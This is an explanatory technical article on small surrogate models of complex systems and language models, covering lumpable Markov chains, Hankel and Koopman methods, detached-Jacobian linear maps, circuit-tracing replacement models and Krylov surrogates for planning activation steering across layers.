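| 2 | 0.510 | 0.690 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.612 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| Long run | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.692 |

The error is 0.15 after one step and at most 0.014 after five. It shrinks because the starting state matters less as the chain runs. Choosing 0.44 instead of 0.45 would make the long-run figure exact, but the first prediction for a chain that starts in C would be off by 0.16.

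If the chain starts in A, the same surrogate is exact for two steps and off by only 0.0015 at the third. The chain enters B and C equally often from A, so 0.45 is the correct probability of returning to A at the next step. If it doesn't return, it is more likely to be in B than in C, and the probability of returning falls to 0.436 and then towards 0.427. The current group is therefore no longer a full state, and an observer who sees only A and D could improve their forecast by remembering how long the chain has been in D.

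With a slightly different row for C, (0.6, 0.05, 0.35), B and C remain equally likely for as long as the chain stays away from A. The surrogate is then exact at every step if the chain starts in A, but still off by 0.15 after one step if it starts in B. Kemeny and Snell call a chain weakly lumpable when its groups form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution, but not necessarily for all. Claims that a surrogate of a language model holds within context are limited in a similar way, because they cover only computations that begin from given prompts.

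### A table of pasts and futures

To find a small state without knowing what is inside a system, one can ask how much its past reveals about its future. In the heated room, suppose the tenant sets the heater to 1 for an hour and then turns it off. The room is 2 degrees warmer than it would have been, then 1.8, then 1.62, losing a tenth of the excess each hour. Arrange these effects in a table, with a row for how long ago the heater was on and a column for how far ahead the tenant wants to predict:

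| Hours since the heater was on | Now | 1 hour ahead | 2 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 1.458 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.458 | 1.312 |

Each row is 0.9 times the one above, so the table has rank 1, however far we extend it. One number is enough to summarise the effect of all past heating on the future. If the walls also stored heat and released it at a different rate, the rank would be 2. The table is a Hankel matrix, a table of pasts against futures in which each entry depends only on the past and future joined together. For a linear system, the matrix's rank is the smallest number of state variables that can reproduce the effects of the inputs.

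For a system that produces symbols at random, each row represents a sequence that has already occurred, and each column represents a sequence that may follow. In this example, the chain above starts in A, and an observer records only A or D at each step. The next table gives the probabilities of three futures after each past: any continuation, A next, and D followed by A.

| Past | C returns to A with probability 0.3 | C returns to A with probability 0.6 |
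|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.80, 0.06 | 1, 0.80, 0.09 |
| A, D | 1, 0.30, 0.21 | 1, 0.45, 0.240 |
| A, D, D | 1, 0.30, 0.21 | 1, 0.436, 0.243 |

(A Hankel matrix would hold the joint probability of past and future. This multiplies each row by a constant and leaves the rank the same.)

In the lumpable chain, the rows for "A, D" and "A, D, D" are identical, and the full table has rank 2. In the other chain, the table has rank 3, so an exact linear surrogate of what the observer sees needs as many numbers as the original chain has states. Its last two rows are still nearly identical, which is why the two-state surrogate does well from A.

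Conversely, if the full table has rank r, there is an exact surrogate with r numbers in its state and one matrix for each symbol. The state can consist of the probabilities of r well-chosen futures. Because the matrices may contain negative numbers, these surrogates can produce some behaviour that no Markov chain with r hidden states can.

A finite part of the table gives only a lower bound on the rank, since including longer pasts or futures may reveal a higher rank. For a language model, the full table has a row for every possible text, so researchers sample it. The extended logit matrix is a version of this table that holds logits instead of probabilities.

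### Measurements that predict themselves

A nonlinear system can sometimes have an exact linear surrogate if the state includes the right measurements. For example, take a system with two numbers and these rules:

next x = 0.9x

next y = 0.5y + x²

The square makes the system nonlinear. But x² itself changes by a simple rule, because the square of 0.9x is 0.81x². If we add w = x² to the state, all three rules become linear:

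next x = 0.9x, next y = 0.5y + w, next w = 0.81w

If x starts at 2 and y at 1, then w starts at 4. The next values of x, y and w are 1.8, 4.5 and 3.24, and 3.24 is the square of 1.8. The surrogate is linear, but its state contains more numbers than the original's. *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Brunton, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) constructs systems of this kind in continuous time.

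The general theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman began in 1931, concerns measurements of a state instead of the state itself. If ψ is a measurement, the Koopman operator K turns it into a new measurement, the value that ψ will have one step later:

(Kψ)(x) = ψ(F(x))

K is linear even if F is not, because the next value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their next values. However, there are infinitely many possible measurements, so K is not an ordinary matrix. It acts as a matrix on any finite set of measurements whose next values are all weighted sums of the set's present values. The weighted sums of such a set form a Koopman-invariant subspace. In the example, x, y and x² are such a set.

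Many systems have no convenient set of measurements. If the rule is next x = x², predicting x requires x², predicting x² requires x⁴, and so on without end. For positive x, though, the single measurement ln x is enough, because its next value is 2 ln x and the exponential function recovers x. The choice of measurements therefore matters a great deal, and Brunton and colleagues describe it as an open problem.

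They also argue that most nonlinear systems have no finite invariant subspace that includes the state itself, because a linear system can have only one isolated resting point and so cannot be equivalent to a system with several. The rule next x = x² has two, at 0 and 1, and taking the logarithm makes it linear only because the logarithm excludes 0. A surrogate for the area around one resting point may exist even when no global one does.

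*On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) requires the state to be included when linear methods are used to analyse the original system. A surrogate that only has to predict one of a language model's logits must have that logit among its measurements or be able to compute it from them, but it does not need the full hidden state.

In practice, researchers choose a set of measurements that is not exactly invariant and fit the matrix that minimises the average squared error over one step. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) defines its linear model of a transformer's layers this way when invariance fails. Dhor and Chen point out that invariance is a real restriction, because the next layer must not take a measurement outside the set. A list of features can describe one layer well without meeting this condition.

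### Why a good one-step fit can fail over many steps

Suppose a surrogate makes an error of at most ε in each step when it starts from the correct small state, and its update rule multiplies any existing error by at most m. Then

error after n steps ≤ ε(1 + m + m² + … + mⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.9, the error cannot exceed 0.1. With m = 1, it can reach 0.5 after 50 steps. With m = 1.1, it can reach 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. These are upper limits, and errors in different directions may partly cancel. In the two-state surrogate above, m is 0.35, so old errors shrink quickly.

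Surrogates with the same one-step accuracy can therefore perform very differently over many steps. A surrogate that uses its own predictions as inputs may also reach states unlike any in the data it was fitted to, where its one-step error is larger than ε.

Researchers often judge whether errors will grow from a matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the directions that it does not turn. If all of them are below 1 in size, every error eventually dies out, but it can grow a great deal first. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.9. An error of 0.01 in the second number becomes an error of 0.1 in the first after one step and about 0.39 after ten, before it shrinks. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, warn about this temporary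 growth in linear models of transformer layers. In a transformer with a few dozen layers, the errors may still be growing at the last layer.

The matrix also shows how a compression that seems reasonable can go wrong. If the first number typically varies by 1 and the second by 0.01, keeping only the direction with the most variation drops the second number, even though it changes the first by about 0.1 at every step. Dhor and Chen prove a related result for linear models of transformer layers whose matrices are non-normal, meaning that their eigenvector directions are not all at right angles. In these models, the directions with the most variation cannot coincide with the ones that carry information from layer to layer.

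When each step is one token, small errors can also change which token comes next. If a surrogate picks the same token as the model 99% of the time under greedy decoding, and its mistakes are independent, it will reproduce an entire 100-token answer only about 37% of the time.

### What a claim about a surrogate has to specify

Whether a surrogate counts as accurate depends on choices that a short summary can easily leave out. A claim that a small model describes a large one should state at least five things:

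- Which inputs it covers. The two-state surrogate is nearly perfect from A and poor from B. For a language model, the claim should name the range of prompts and anything else the surrogate receives. Dhor and Chen treat the contributions of attention as outside inputs, so their model follows one token's hidden state but does not compute what arrives from the other tokens.
- Which clock it uses: layers, tokens, sentences or something else.
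- Which quantity it predicts. The two-state surrogate gives the long-run share of time in A to within 0.005. But starting from B, the true probability of staying out of A for ten steps in a row is 0.0052, and the surrogate gives 0.0025, less than half.
- How many steps ahead it predicts, and whether researchers reset it to the true state after each step or let it run on its own predictions.
- Which trivial baseline it beats.

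The choice of baseline can change whether a surrogate is judged good or bad. Starting from C, a constant guess of the long-run share, 0.6875, is more accurate than the two-state surrogate at each of the first four steps. Starting from B, the surrogate is more accurate for the first four steps, and the constant guess is slightly more accurate at the fifth.

The obvious baseline for predictions from layer to layer is no change. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a copy of the old vector is often close to the new one. If the hidden state has length 100, the layer adds a vector of length 5, and the surrogate's prediction is off by 4, then the error is 4% of the hidden state's length but 80% of the change. Kim and colleagues therefore divide the error by the size of the change, after rescaling the hidden states to a common spread. They treat the ratio mainly as a warning sign, because a tiny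 error can produce a large ratio when the layer changes almost nothing.

### A small state is not a short description

A surrogate with a few numbers in its state may still need an enormous set of rules. Ashby describes a machine with inputs as a collection of update rules, one for each input value. Sometimes a one-line formula covers them all. For example, "next n = n + a" gives a different rule for each value of a. Without such a formula, someone has to list the rules one by one. When several inputs act together, there may be as many rules as combinations of their values.

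Suppose a surrogate for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten numbers in its state and a separate ten-by-ten matrix for each token. The matrices contain 10 million numbers in total. With 100 numbers in the state, each matrix is 100 by 100, and the total rises to a billion. That is far fewer than the 405 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 405B, but still too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

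The complexity can also hide in the readout. Number the tokens from 1 to 99,999, let k be the number of the newest token, and start with z = 0. Then use this rule:

next z = (k + z) / 100,000

A single number z can record a whole text if each new token's five-digit ID is inserted right after the decimal point, ahead of the earlier digits. After tokens 17 and 4,211, for example, z is 0.0421100017. This gives an exact surrogate of any language model whose token IDs fit in five digits, with one number in its state and a one-line update rule. However, its readout has to decode the text and then do everything the language model does. It also needs unlimited precision, since a number with 16 digits has room for only three tokens. The number of variables in a state therefore means little unless we also limit their precision and the complexity of the update rule and the readout.

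A system with a short description can also need a large state. The rule "repeat the token from 1,000 places ago" fits in a sentence, but a system that follows it has to store the last 1,000 tokens.

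## Linear maps that are exact for a single input

If a surrogate has to cover only one prompt, it can be a linear map and still match a language model to within rounding error. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computes such maps for several families of open-weight models without any further training. For a prompt of k tokens with starting vectors x₁ to x_k, there is one matrix per token:

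output vector = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

The output vector is the vector the model multiplies by its last matrix to get the logits. Golden measures the error as the length of the difference between the two sides, divided by the length of the output vector. With 64-bit numbers, the error is below 10⁻¹³. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), gives errors of about 10⁻⁶ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ for 16-bit numbers, as expected if the only errors come from rounding.

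### Freezing part of each step

The method works because each nonlinear step in these transformers can take the form

output = A(x) · x

where A(x) is a matrix whose entries depend on the input x. Golden runs the model on a prompt and then computes a Jacobian by automatic differentiation, but holds every A(x) fixed at the value it had during the run. The programming library PyTorch calls this operation "detach", so Golden calls the result a detached Jacobian. The model's output stays the same, since the frozen values are the ones it has just computed.

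Layer normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. In the variant that Llama 3 uses, this measure is the root mean square of the entries. For (1, 7) it is 5, so the output is (0.2, 1.4). Golden holds the 5 fixed, which turns the operation into division by 5, a linear map. This map gives the correct output for (1, 7) but not for (2, 14), where it gives (0.4, 2.8) and the true output is still (0.2, 1.4).

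The feedforward step in Llama 3 has a gate. The model multiplies the hidden state by two different matrices, W and Z, applies a function called Swish to the first result, and multiplies the two results entry by entry:

Swish(Wx) × Zx, where Swish(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Golden freezes the whole Swish factor, so each entry of Zx is multiplied by a fixed number. Other models use somewhat different functions that also have their input as a plain factor. Golden keeps that factor and freezes the rest.

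In attention, Golden freezes the softmax weights. Each value vector is a matrix times a hidden state, so the head's output is then linear in the hidden states. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their values are the scalars 4 and 1, the output is 3.1. If the first value rises to 5, the frozen map gives 3.8. But a change in that token's hidden state usually changes its key as well. If the weights become 0.8 and 0.2 as a result, the true output is 4.2.

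Every other step either multiplies by a fixed matrix or adds a result to the hidden state, so the whole chain is linear once these parts are frozen. The method requires that the model's layers add no fixed vectors, known as biases, because they would make the map affine.

### The detached Jacobian and the ordinary one

A network with one unit and one input shows why the map is exact at one point and unreliable elsewhere. Let the unit compute Swish(x). For an input of 2, the factor 1 / (1 + e⁻²) is 0.881, so the output is 1.762. Golden's method freezes the 0.881 and gives the map "multiply by 0.881". The ordinary derivative at 2 is 1.091, because it also includes the change in the factor as x changes. To use it for prediction, one starts from the known output and adds the derivative times the change in input:

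| Input | True output | Detached map from 2 | Prediction from the ordinary derivative at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

When the input rises from 2 to 2.1, the detached map underestimates the rise in output by about a fifth, while the ordinary derivative is almost exactly right. At an input of −2, both are far off.

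Golden also multiplies the ordinary Jacobian by the input and finds that the result is far from the model's output. In the one-unit network, this gives 1.091 × 2 = 2.182 instead of 1.762. The product equals the output only for functions whose output doubles when the input doubles. Networks that set negative numbers to zero and have no biases have this property, and Golden took the idea from work on image-cleaning networks built this way. Doubling the input to normalisation doesn't change its output, so its ordinary Jacobian times the input is zero. The ordinary Jacobian is meant for small changes, so these mismatches are not a defect in it.

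The detached Jacobian also depends on which part one freezes. Take a unit that multiplies its two inputs, a and b, at the point (3, 2), where the output is 6. Freezing a gives the row (0, 3), and freezing b gives the row (2, 0). Both rows give exactly 6 when multiplied by the input, but the first map depends only on b and the second only on a. The ordinary Jacobian is their sum, (2, 3), which gives 12 when multiplied by the input. Llama's gated step is also a product, so Golden could have frozen Zx and part of the Swish instead and obtained different matrices with the same accuracy.

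The same split appears in attention. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) writes a head's ordinary Jacobian as a term with frozen attention weights plus a term for the change in those weights. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) calls these terms transport and gating. The detached Jacobian keeps only the transport term, so it omits how one token can redirect attention to another.

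Every new prompt and every new token therefore needs new matrices. In one of Golden's examples, Llama 3.2 3B starts with only a beginning-of-text marker and generates "The 2019-2020 season" token by token. The marker's starting vector stays the same, but its matrix is different for each prediction. Golden expects even a short move away from the original vectors to produce a very different detached Jacobian, but argues that this matters less for language models because real inputs are always tokens from a fixed list. That argument is fair for vectors that fall between tokens, but replacing one word with another is a large jump to a different token's vector, and the old matrices do not predict its effect.

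Researchers who change hidden states directly do need the space in between, so they use ordinary Jacobians. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) computes them layer by layer in Llama and Qwen models and finds some similarity between the Jacobians for different prompts. Averaging them is still risky because an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*.

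### What Golden found in the matrices

Golden applied the method to Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and also to Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. The earlier version included a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, each starting vector has 3,072 entries, so each matrix has about 9.4 million. For an eight-token prompt, the complete map contains about 75 million numbers and describes the choice of one next token. Computing it took about ten seconds on a GPU.

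To find out whether such a large map has a simpler form, Golden splits each matrix into pieces of rank 1. Each piece takes the dot product of the input with one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, that piece has the greatest influence on most inputs. Golden summarises this with the stable rank:

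stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For later tokens, Qwen's matrices had higher stable ranks than Llama's. Golden also computed a separate map up to the output of each layer of Llama 3.2 3B, and the stable rank of these maps fell with depth.

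Golden translates the directions into tokens. For output directions, he uses the model's last matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For input directions, he finds the tokens whose starting vectors are most similar to the direction. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its leading output directions decode to tokens such as "most" and "first", and its input directions decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear relation to the prompt.

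Qwen 3 14B continues the same prompt with "only". Golden omits this model's early layers from the table because their directions decode to nothing intelligible. From layer 25 onward, words about bridges, roads and exits appear. In the last layer shown, the leading direction for the first token decodes to "only", "first", "last" and "most", and weaker directions decode to "coast", "span" and "deck". Other directions decode to "Kuwait" and "Saskatchewan", and in slightly earlier layers to "Saddam" and "Elvis".

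Golden suggests that the leading direction provides common words and grammatical structure, and that the weaker ones add meaning. After "To see", for example, the leading directions of both Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B include "the", "a" and "what". He counts 21 of the 100 phrases as fitting this pattern.

### Replacement models in circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) freeze some of the same parts, but their aim is to describe how a model reaches an answer in steps that a person can label. They first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feedforward steps. Each of its units, called features, computes a weighted sum of the hidden state at one layer and outputs zero unless the sum passes a threshold. An active feature contributes to the reconstruction at its own layer and at later ones. Training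 penalises both errors and the number of active features, to keep that number small enough for a person to follow.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

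The team then ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its feedforward steps and left attention unchanged. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the team kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, errors build up from layer to layer.

A local replacement model is built for a particular prompt. It uses the attention weights and normalisation denominators from the original run, and at every layer and token it adds an error term, which is the difference between the true feedforward output and the transcoder's version. Its hidden states and logits therefore match the original exactly. The sum that determines whether a feature is active is a linear combination of earlier active features, the tokens' starting vectors and the error terms, so the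 thresholds are the only nonlinear part left.

The researchers can draw the result as a graph. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's initial in the correct position. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one of these words in the original model, the features for its initial became weaker, as the graph predicts. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds such graphs for other models that have trained transcoders.

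The exact match alone does not support any of this, because a transcoder that always output zero would also match exactly, with the error terms containing everything. Ameisen and colleagues say that a local replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, and they test this by disturbing both models in the same way. One layer later, the effects on the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). Over more layers the effects diverged, especially in size. The graphs did better at ranking influences. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature.

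Freezing attention hides why the model attends where it does, a limitation these tests do not fully capture. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph starts from a feature that marks option B as correct and does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the answer. The researchers call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases. Golden's maps have the same limitation because they also hold the attention weights fixed.

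### How much the low rank adds

Golden concludes that language models can be interpreted through these maps, and that computing them for many predictions would reduce interpretability to the "difficult but tractable problem of analyzing many equivalent linear systems". But any function has an exact linear map at any single input other than zero. For an input x of length |x| and any output y, even one picked at random, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is yᵢxⱼ / |x|² turns x into y. If x is (1, 2) and y is (10, 5), the rows of the matrix are (2, 4) and (1, 2).

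This matrix has rank 1, so low rank alone is not enough to show that Golden's maps are informative. Its output direction is y, which decodes to the model's most likely next tokens, and its input direction is x, which decodes to the input token. Anyone could therefore get "most" from the output direction and "bridge" from the input direction using the prompt and the final output vector, without examining any layer. With several input tokens, the same construction works if each token's matrix produces an equal share of y.

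Golden's matrices contain more than that, because they are computed from the model's weights by a fixed procedure that could have produced a high rank. If the layers of Llama 3.2 3B added nothing to the hidden state, for example, the map would be the identity matrix, which has a stable rank of 3,072. The measured values mean that, with gates and attention weights held fixed, one direction in a token's starting vector affects the output far more than a typical direction does. The maps also divide the output unequally among the tokens. In the last layer shown for Qwen 3 14B, the leading direction for the token "bridge" decodes mainly to "bridge" and its variants. If the output vector were divided equally, each token's share would decode to "only".

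It is less clear whether training produced the low rank, since depth alone could also do so. If each of 28 layers stretches one direction 1.2 times as much as any other, and these directions line up, the whole stack stretches it about 165 times as much. Products of random matrices also tend to develop a dominant direction. Golden's main analysis does not include a comparison with an untrained network of the same shape, which would help separate the effect of depth from that of training.

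Even when the stable rank is low, the leading piece may also not be enough to rebuild the output. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 2. Its stable rank is 1.04. For the input (0.1, 1), the output is (1, 2), and keeping only the leading piece gives (1, 0), an error of 89%. The error is large because this input lies mostly along the second axis, and the stable rank is computed from the matrix alone.

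As further support, Golden used the maps to steer three models in a pilot experiment. He computed the map up to a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the starting vectors of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the hidden states at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco", which shows that the map's output directions can influence what the model writes. But if a map is close to rank 1, its output points in nearly the same direction whatever the new prompt is, so the procedure resembles the established technique of adding a fixed vector to the hidden state. The experiment does not test whether a map from one prompt can predict the model's own answer to another.

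Predicting that answer would require knowing how the frozen values change from prompt to prompt. Golden obtains these values by running the full network on each prompt.

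## A small linear model of how a change passes through the layers

Golden's maps reproduce a single output exactly, but they do not predict what happens when something inside the model changes. Nettasinghe and Joseph study this by adding a small vector to the hidden state of a prompt's last token at one layer, to see how much this changes a chosen score at the top of the network. Their surrogate tracks the effect through the layers with 32 numbers, while a hidden state in GPT-2-large, the largest model they tested, has 1,280.

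The question has a practical use in activation steering, where engineers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states as it runs, for example to make its text less toxic. They often choose by trial and error which layers to add the vector to and how strongly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 because this gave better results than layer 50, for which a matching tool was available. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the same strength at every layer it steers and lists a separate strength for each layer as future work.

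### From labelled prompts to a chain of Jacobians

The method starts with a concept, such as toxicity, and a set of prompts that people have labelled as toxic or not. At each layer, Nettasinghe and Joseph average the last token's hidden state over the toxic prompts and, separately, over the others. The difference, scaled to length 1, is that layer's concept direction. If each hidden state had two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for the toxic prompts and (0, 5) for the others, the difference would be (3, −4) and the concept direction (0.6, −0.8).

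The score is the dot product of the last token's final hidden state with the concept direction at the top of the network. To test a layer, the researchers push the hidden state along that layer's concept direction just before the layer acts. The layer's gain is the change in the score divided by the size of the push. For example, if a push of 0.1 raises the score by 0.25, the gain is 2.5. The gains of all the layers form the gain profile.

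For a small push, each layer's Jacobian predicts what comes out:

change after the layer = J × (change before the layer + push)

Multiplying the change by each layer's Jacobian in turn gives the change at the top layer. When Nettasinghe and Joseph compute J, they hold the hidden states of all earlier tokens fixed and vary only that of the last token. This loses no accuracy, because changing the last token cannot affect earlier ones. If an engineer steered every token of the prompt, the surrogate would also need to track the changes in the earlier tokens.

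### Keeping 32 directions

A model with two layers and three numbers per hidden state shows what the compression has to preserve. The concept direction is (1, 0, 0) throughout, so the score is the first number. Both layers' Jacobians have the rows (1, 0.5, 0), (0.4, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A push of 1 along the concept direction before the first layer becomes (1, 0.4, 0) after that layer and (1.2, 0.8, 0) after the second, so the score rises by 1.2. The same push before the second layer raises the score by 1, so the gain profile is 1.2 and 1.

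A surrogate that keeps only the first number predicts gains of 1 and 1. It omits an indirect effect, in which the first layer changes the second number by 0.4 and the second layer adds half of that change to the first number. A surrogate that keeps the first two numbers predicts the gains exactly. The third number does not affect the gains, even if it varies more from prompt to prompt than the other two.

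Nettasinghe and Joseph choose which directions to keep by tracking where a push goes. They average the effects of the Jacobians over 128 prompts, apply these averages to a push repeatedly, and keep the new directions that appear. These directions form a Krylov basis. In the example, the first application gives (1, 0.4, 0). Removing the part along the concept direction and scaling the rest to length 1 leaves (0, 1, 0), and further applications add no new directions. In GPT-2, the surrogate keeps the concept direction at each layer plus 31 directions from this procedure.

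All prompts in a task share these directions, but each prompt has its own small matrix for every layer. To fill in the matrix, the researchers multiply each of the 32 directions by the prompt's Jacobian and record how much of the result lies along each of the 32 directions kept for the next layer. The update rule is then

next r = A·r + b·u

Here r holds the surrogate's 32 numbers, A is the small matrix, u is the size of the push at this layer, and b describes the effect that a push of size 1 has after the layer. To predict a layer's gain, one starts with its b and multiplies by the A of each later layer in turn. The first entry of the result is the predicted gain, because the first direction kept at the top is the concept direction.

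In GPT-2-large, the small matrices and vectors for one prompt contain about 38,000 numbers, compared with 59 million in the full Jacobians. The researchers compute only the products they need and never build the full Jacobians.

### Ten tasks and three sizes of GPT-2

The tests cover ten tasks, each with two classes of text. Four involve telling positive reviews from negative ones, using data from Amazon, Yelp, the film site IMDB and a collection of short film-review sentences. One involves answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and another involves judging whether one sentence follows from a second. The other four involve detecting toxic comments and ironic, hateful or offensive tweets. Some prompts end with a cue, such as "Overall, I feel" after each review, so that the last token comes just before the model would give a verdict.

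Nettasinghe and Joseph split each task's prompts into three separate sets. Where the data allowed, they used 400 prompts per class to find the concept directions, 200 per class to compute the surrogate, and 200 per class to measure the true gains. To measure the gain at each layer, they ran the full model with a push of 0.1 at that layer and again with a push of −0.1, then divided the difference between the two average scores by 0.2.

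In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured profiles had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 in every task shown. The profiles vary a lot between tasks. In some, the gain rises almost steadily towards the last layers, and in others it has a broad plateau in the middle and late layers or goes up and down. Always intervening at the last layer would therefore often miss the most sensitive one.

The researchers also varied the size of the push from 0.01 to 0.5, and agreement stayed high over a broad range. Agreement improved as they kept more directions, then levelled off. When they replaced the 31 Krylov directions with random ones, the predictions got worse, especially on the harder tasks.

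They then repeated the procedure on two smaller models from the same family, always with 32 directions. The correlations below are averages over the tasks and three random seeds:

| Model | Layers | Numbers per hidden state | Mean Spearman | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

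Nettasinghe and Joseph regard it as their most surprising finding that a surrogate of the same order describes the response to small pushes better in larger models than in smaller ones, even though larger models are more complex as a whole.

### Dividing a push among the layers

The gains also tell an engineer how to divide a push among several layers. If the pushes are small, their effects on the score add up:

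change in score = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₃u₃ + …

where h is a layer's gain and u is the push there. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy of a schedule as the sum of the squared pushes. The schedule that reaches a target with the least energy makes each push proportional to the layer's gain:

push at layer k = target × hₖ / (h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + …)

Suppose three layers have gains of 1, 2 and 2, and the target is 0.9. The squared gains sum to 9, so each push is a tenth of the gain. All three schedules below reach the target:

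| Schedule | Pushes | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the gains | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Uniform | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.0972 |
| Last layer only | 0, 0, 0.45 | 0.2025 |

The researchers applied the surrogate's gains to the real GPT-2-large and scaled the whole schedule until the score had moved by 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. The surrogate's schedule needed the least energy, or tied for the least, in every task and at every target. A uniform schedule often needed two to five times as much. Pushing only at the last layer frequently took about ten times as much, and pushing at a single early or random layer often took even more.

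Much of the advantage over single layers comes from spreading the push. With 36 equal gains, pushing at one layer would take 36 times the energy of a uniform schedule. The comparison with the uniform schedule is more informative. As long as the effects add up, the ratio of the uniform schedule's energy to the optimal schedule's is the mean of the squared gains divided by the square of the mean gain. This ratio is 1.08 for gains of 1, 2 and 2. It reaches 2 when the standard deviation of the gains equals their mean, and 5 when it is twice the mean, so the gain profiles in GPT-2-large must be very uneven.

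However, the formula works with gains from any source. An engineer could measure them in the model itself, with two runs per layer for each prompt. Backpropagation takes even less compute, because one backward pass gives the derivative of the score with respect to the last token's hidden state at every layer. The dot product of each derivative with the concept direction is the exact gain for a tiny push. An engineer can therefore find a good schedule without the surrogate, although the experiment shows that the surrogate's gains are accurate enough to find one.

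The schedule that uses the least energy may also not be the one that harms the text least. *Steering by Influence* suggests that pushing harder in the middle layers may disrupt a model less than pushing harder in the early or late layers, and it proposes comparing steering methods at equal text quality.

### How many directions a push needs

If the surrogate kept all 1,280 directions, its prediction for a prompt would follow from the chain rule, so it would be correct for a small enough push, whatever the network had learned. In the experiments, however, 32 directions were enough, and the resulting profile also fit other prompts from the same task. How surprising this is depends partly on how many directions any such surrogate must keep.

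Control engineers keep an internal direction if the inputs can excite it (controllability) and it affects the output (observability). *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) applies both ideas to toy networks. Moon chooses an input, collects the activity of all hidden units in one vector, and computes two Jacobians at that input. B measures how the hidden units respond to the input, and C measures how the output responds to the hidden units.

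Moon forms two matrices, called Gramians, from B and C. The controllability Gramian is B times its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), and its diagonal gives each unit's squared sensitivity to the input. The observability Gramian is the transpose of C times C, and its diagonal gives the squared sensitivity of the output to each unit. Moon then multiplies the two Gramians and takes the square roots of the product's eigenvalues. These square roots, called Hankel singular values, rank internal directions by how much they carry from input to output. Engineers simplify a linear system by dropping the directions with small values.

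One of his networks has one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, the four units' sensitivities to the input are 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073. The output's sensitivities to the two units in the second layer are 0.689 and −0.438. Only one Hankel singular value is not zero:

0.464 × 0.689 − 0.073 × 0.438 = 0.288

This is also the ordinary derivative of the output with respect to the input. A network with one input and one output can have only one such value in this analysis, even if it has a million hidden units. Because Moon's second network has two inputs, two outputs and six hidden units, it can have two. They are 0.198 and 0.003, so near this input nearly all the influence passes along one direction. When Moon moved the input to a region where the units hardly respond, the larger value fell to 0.060.

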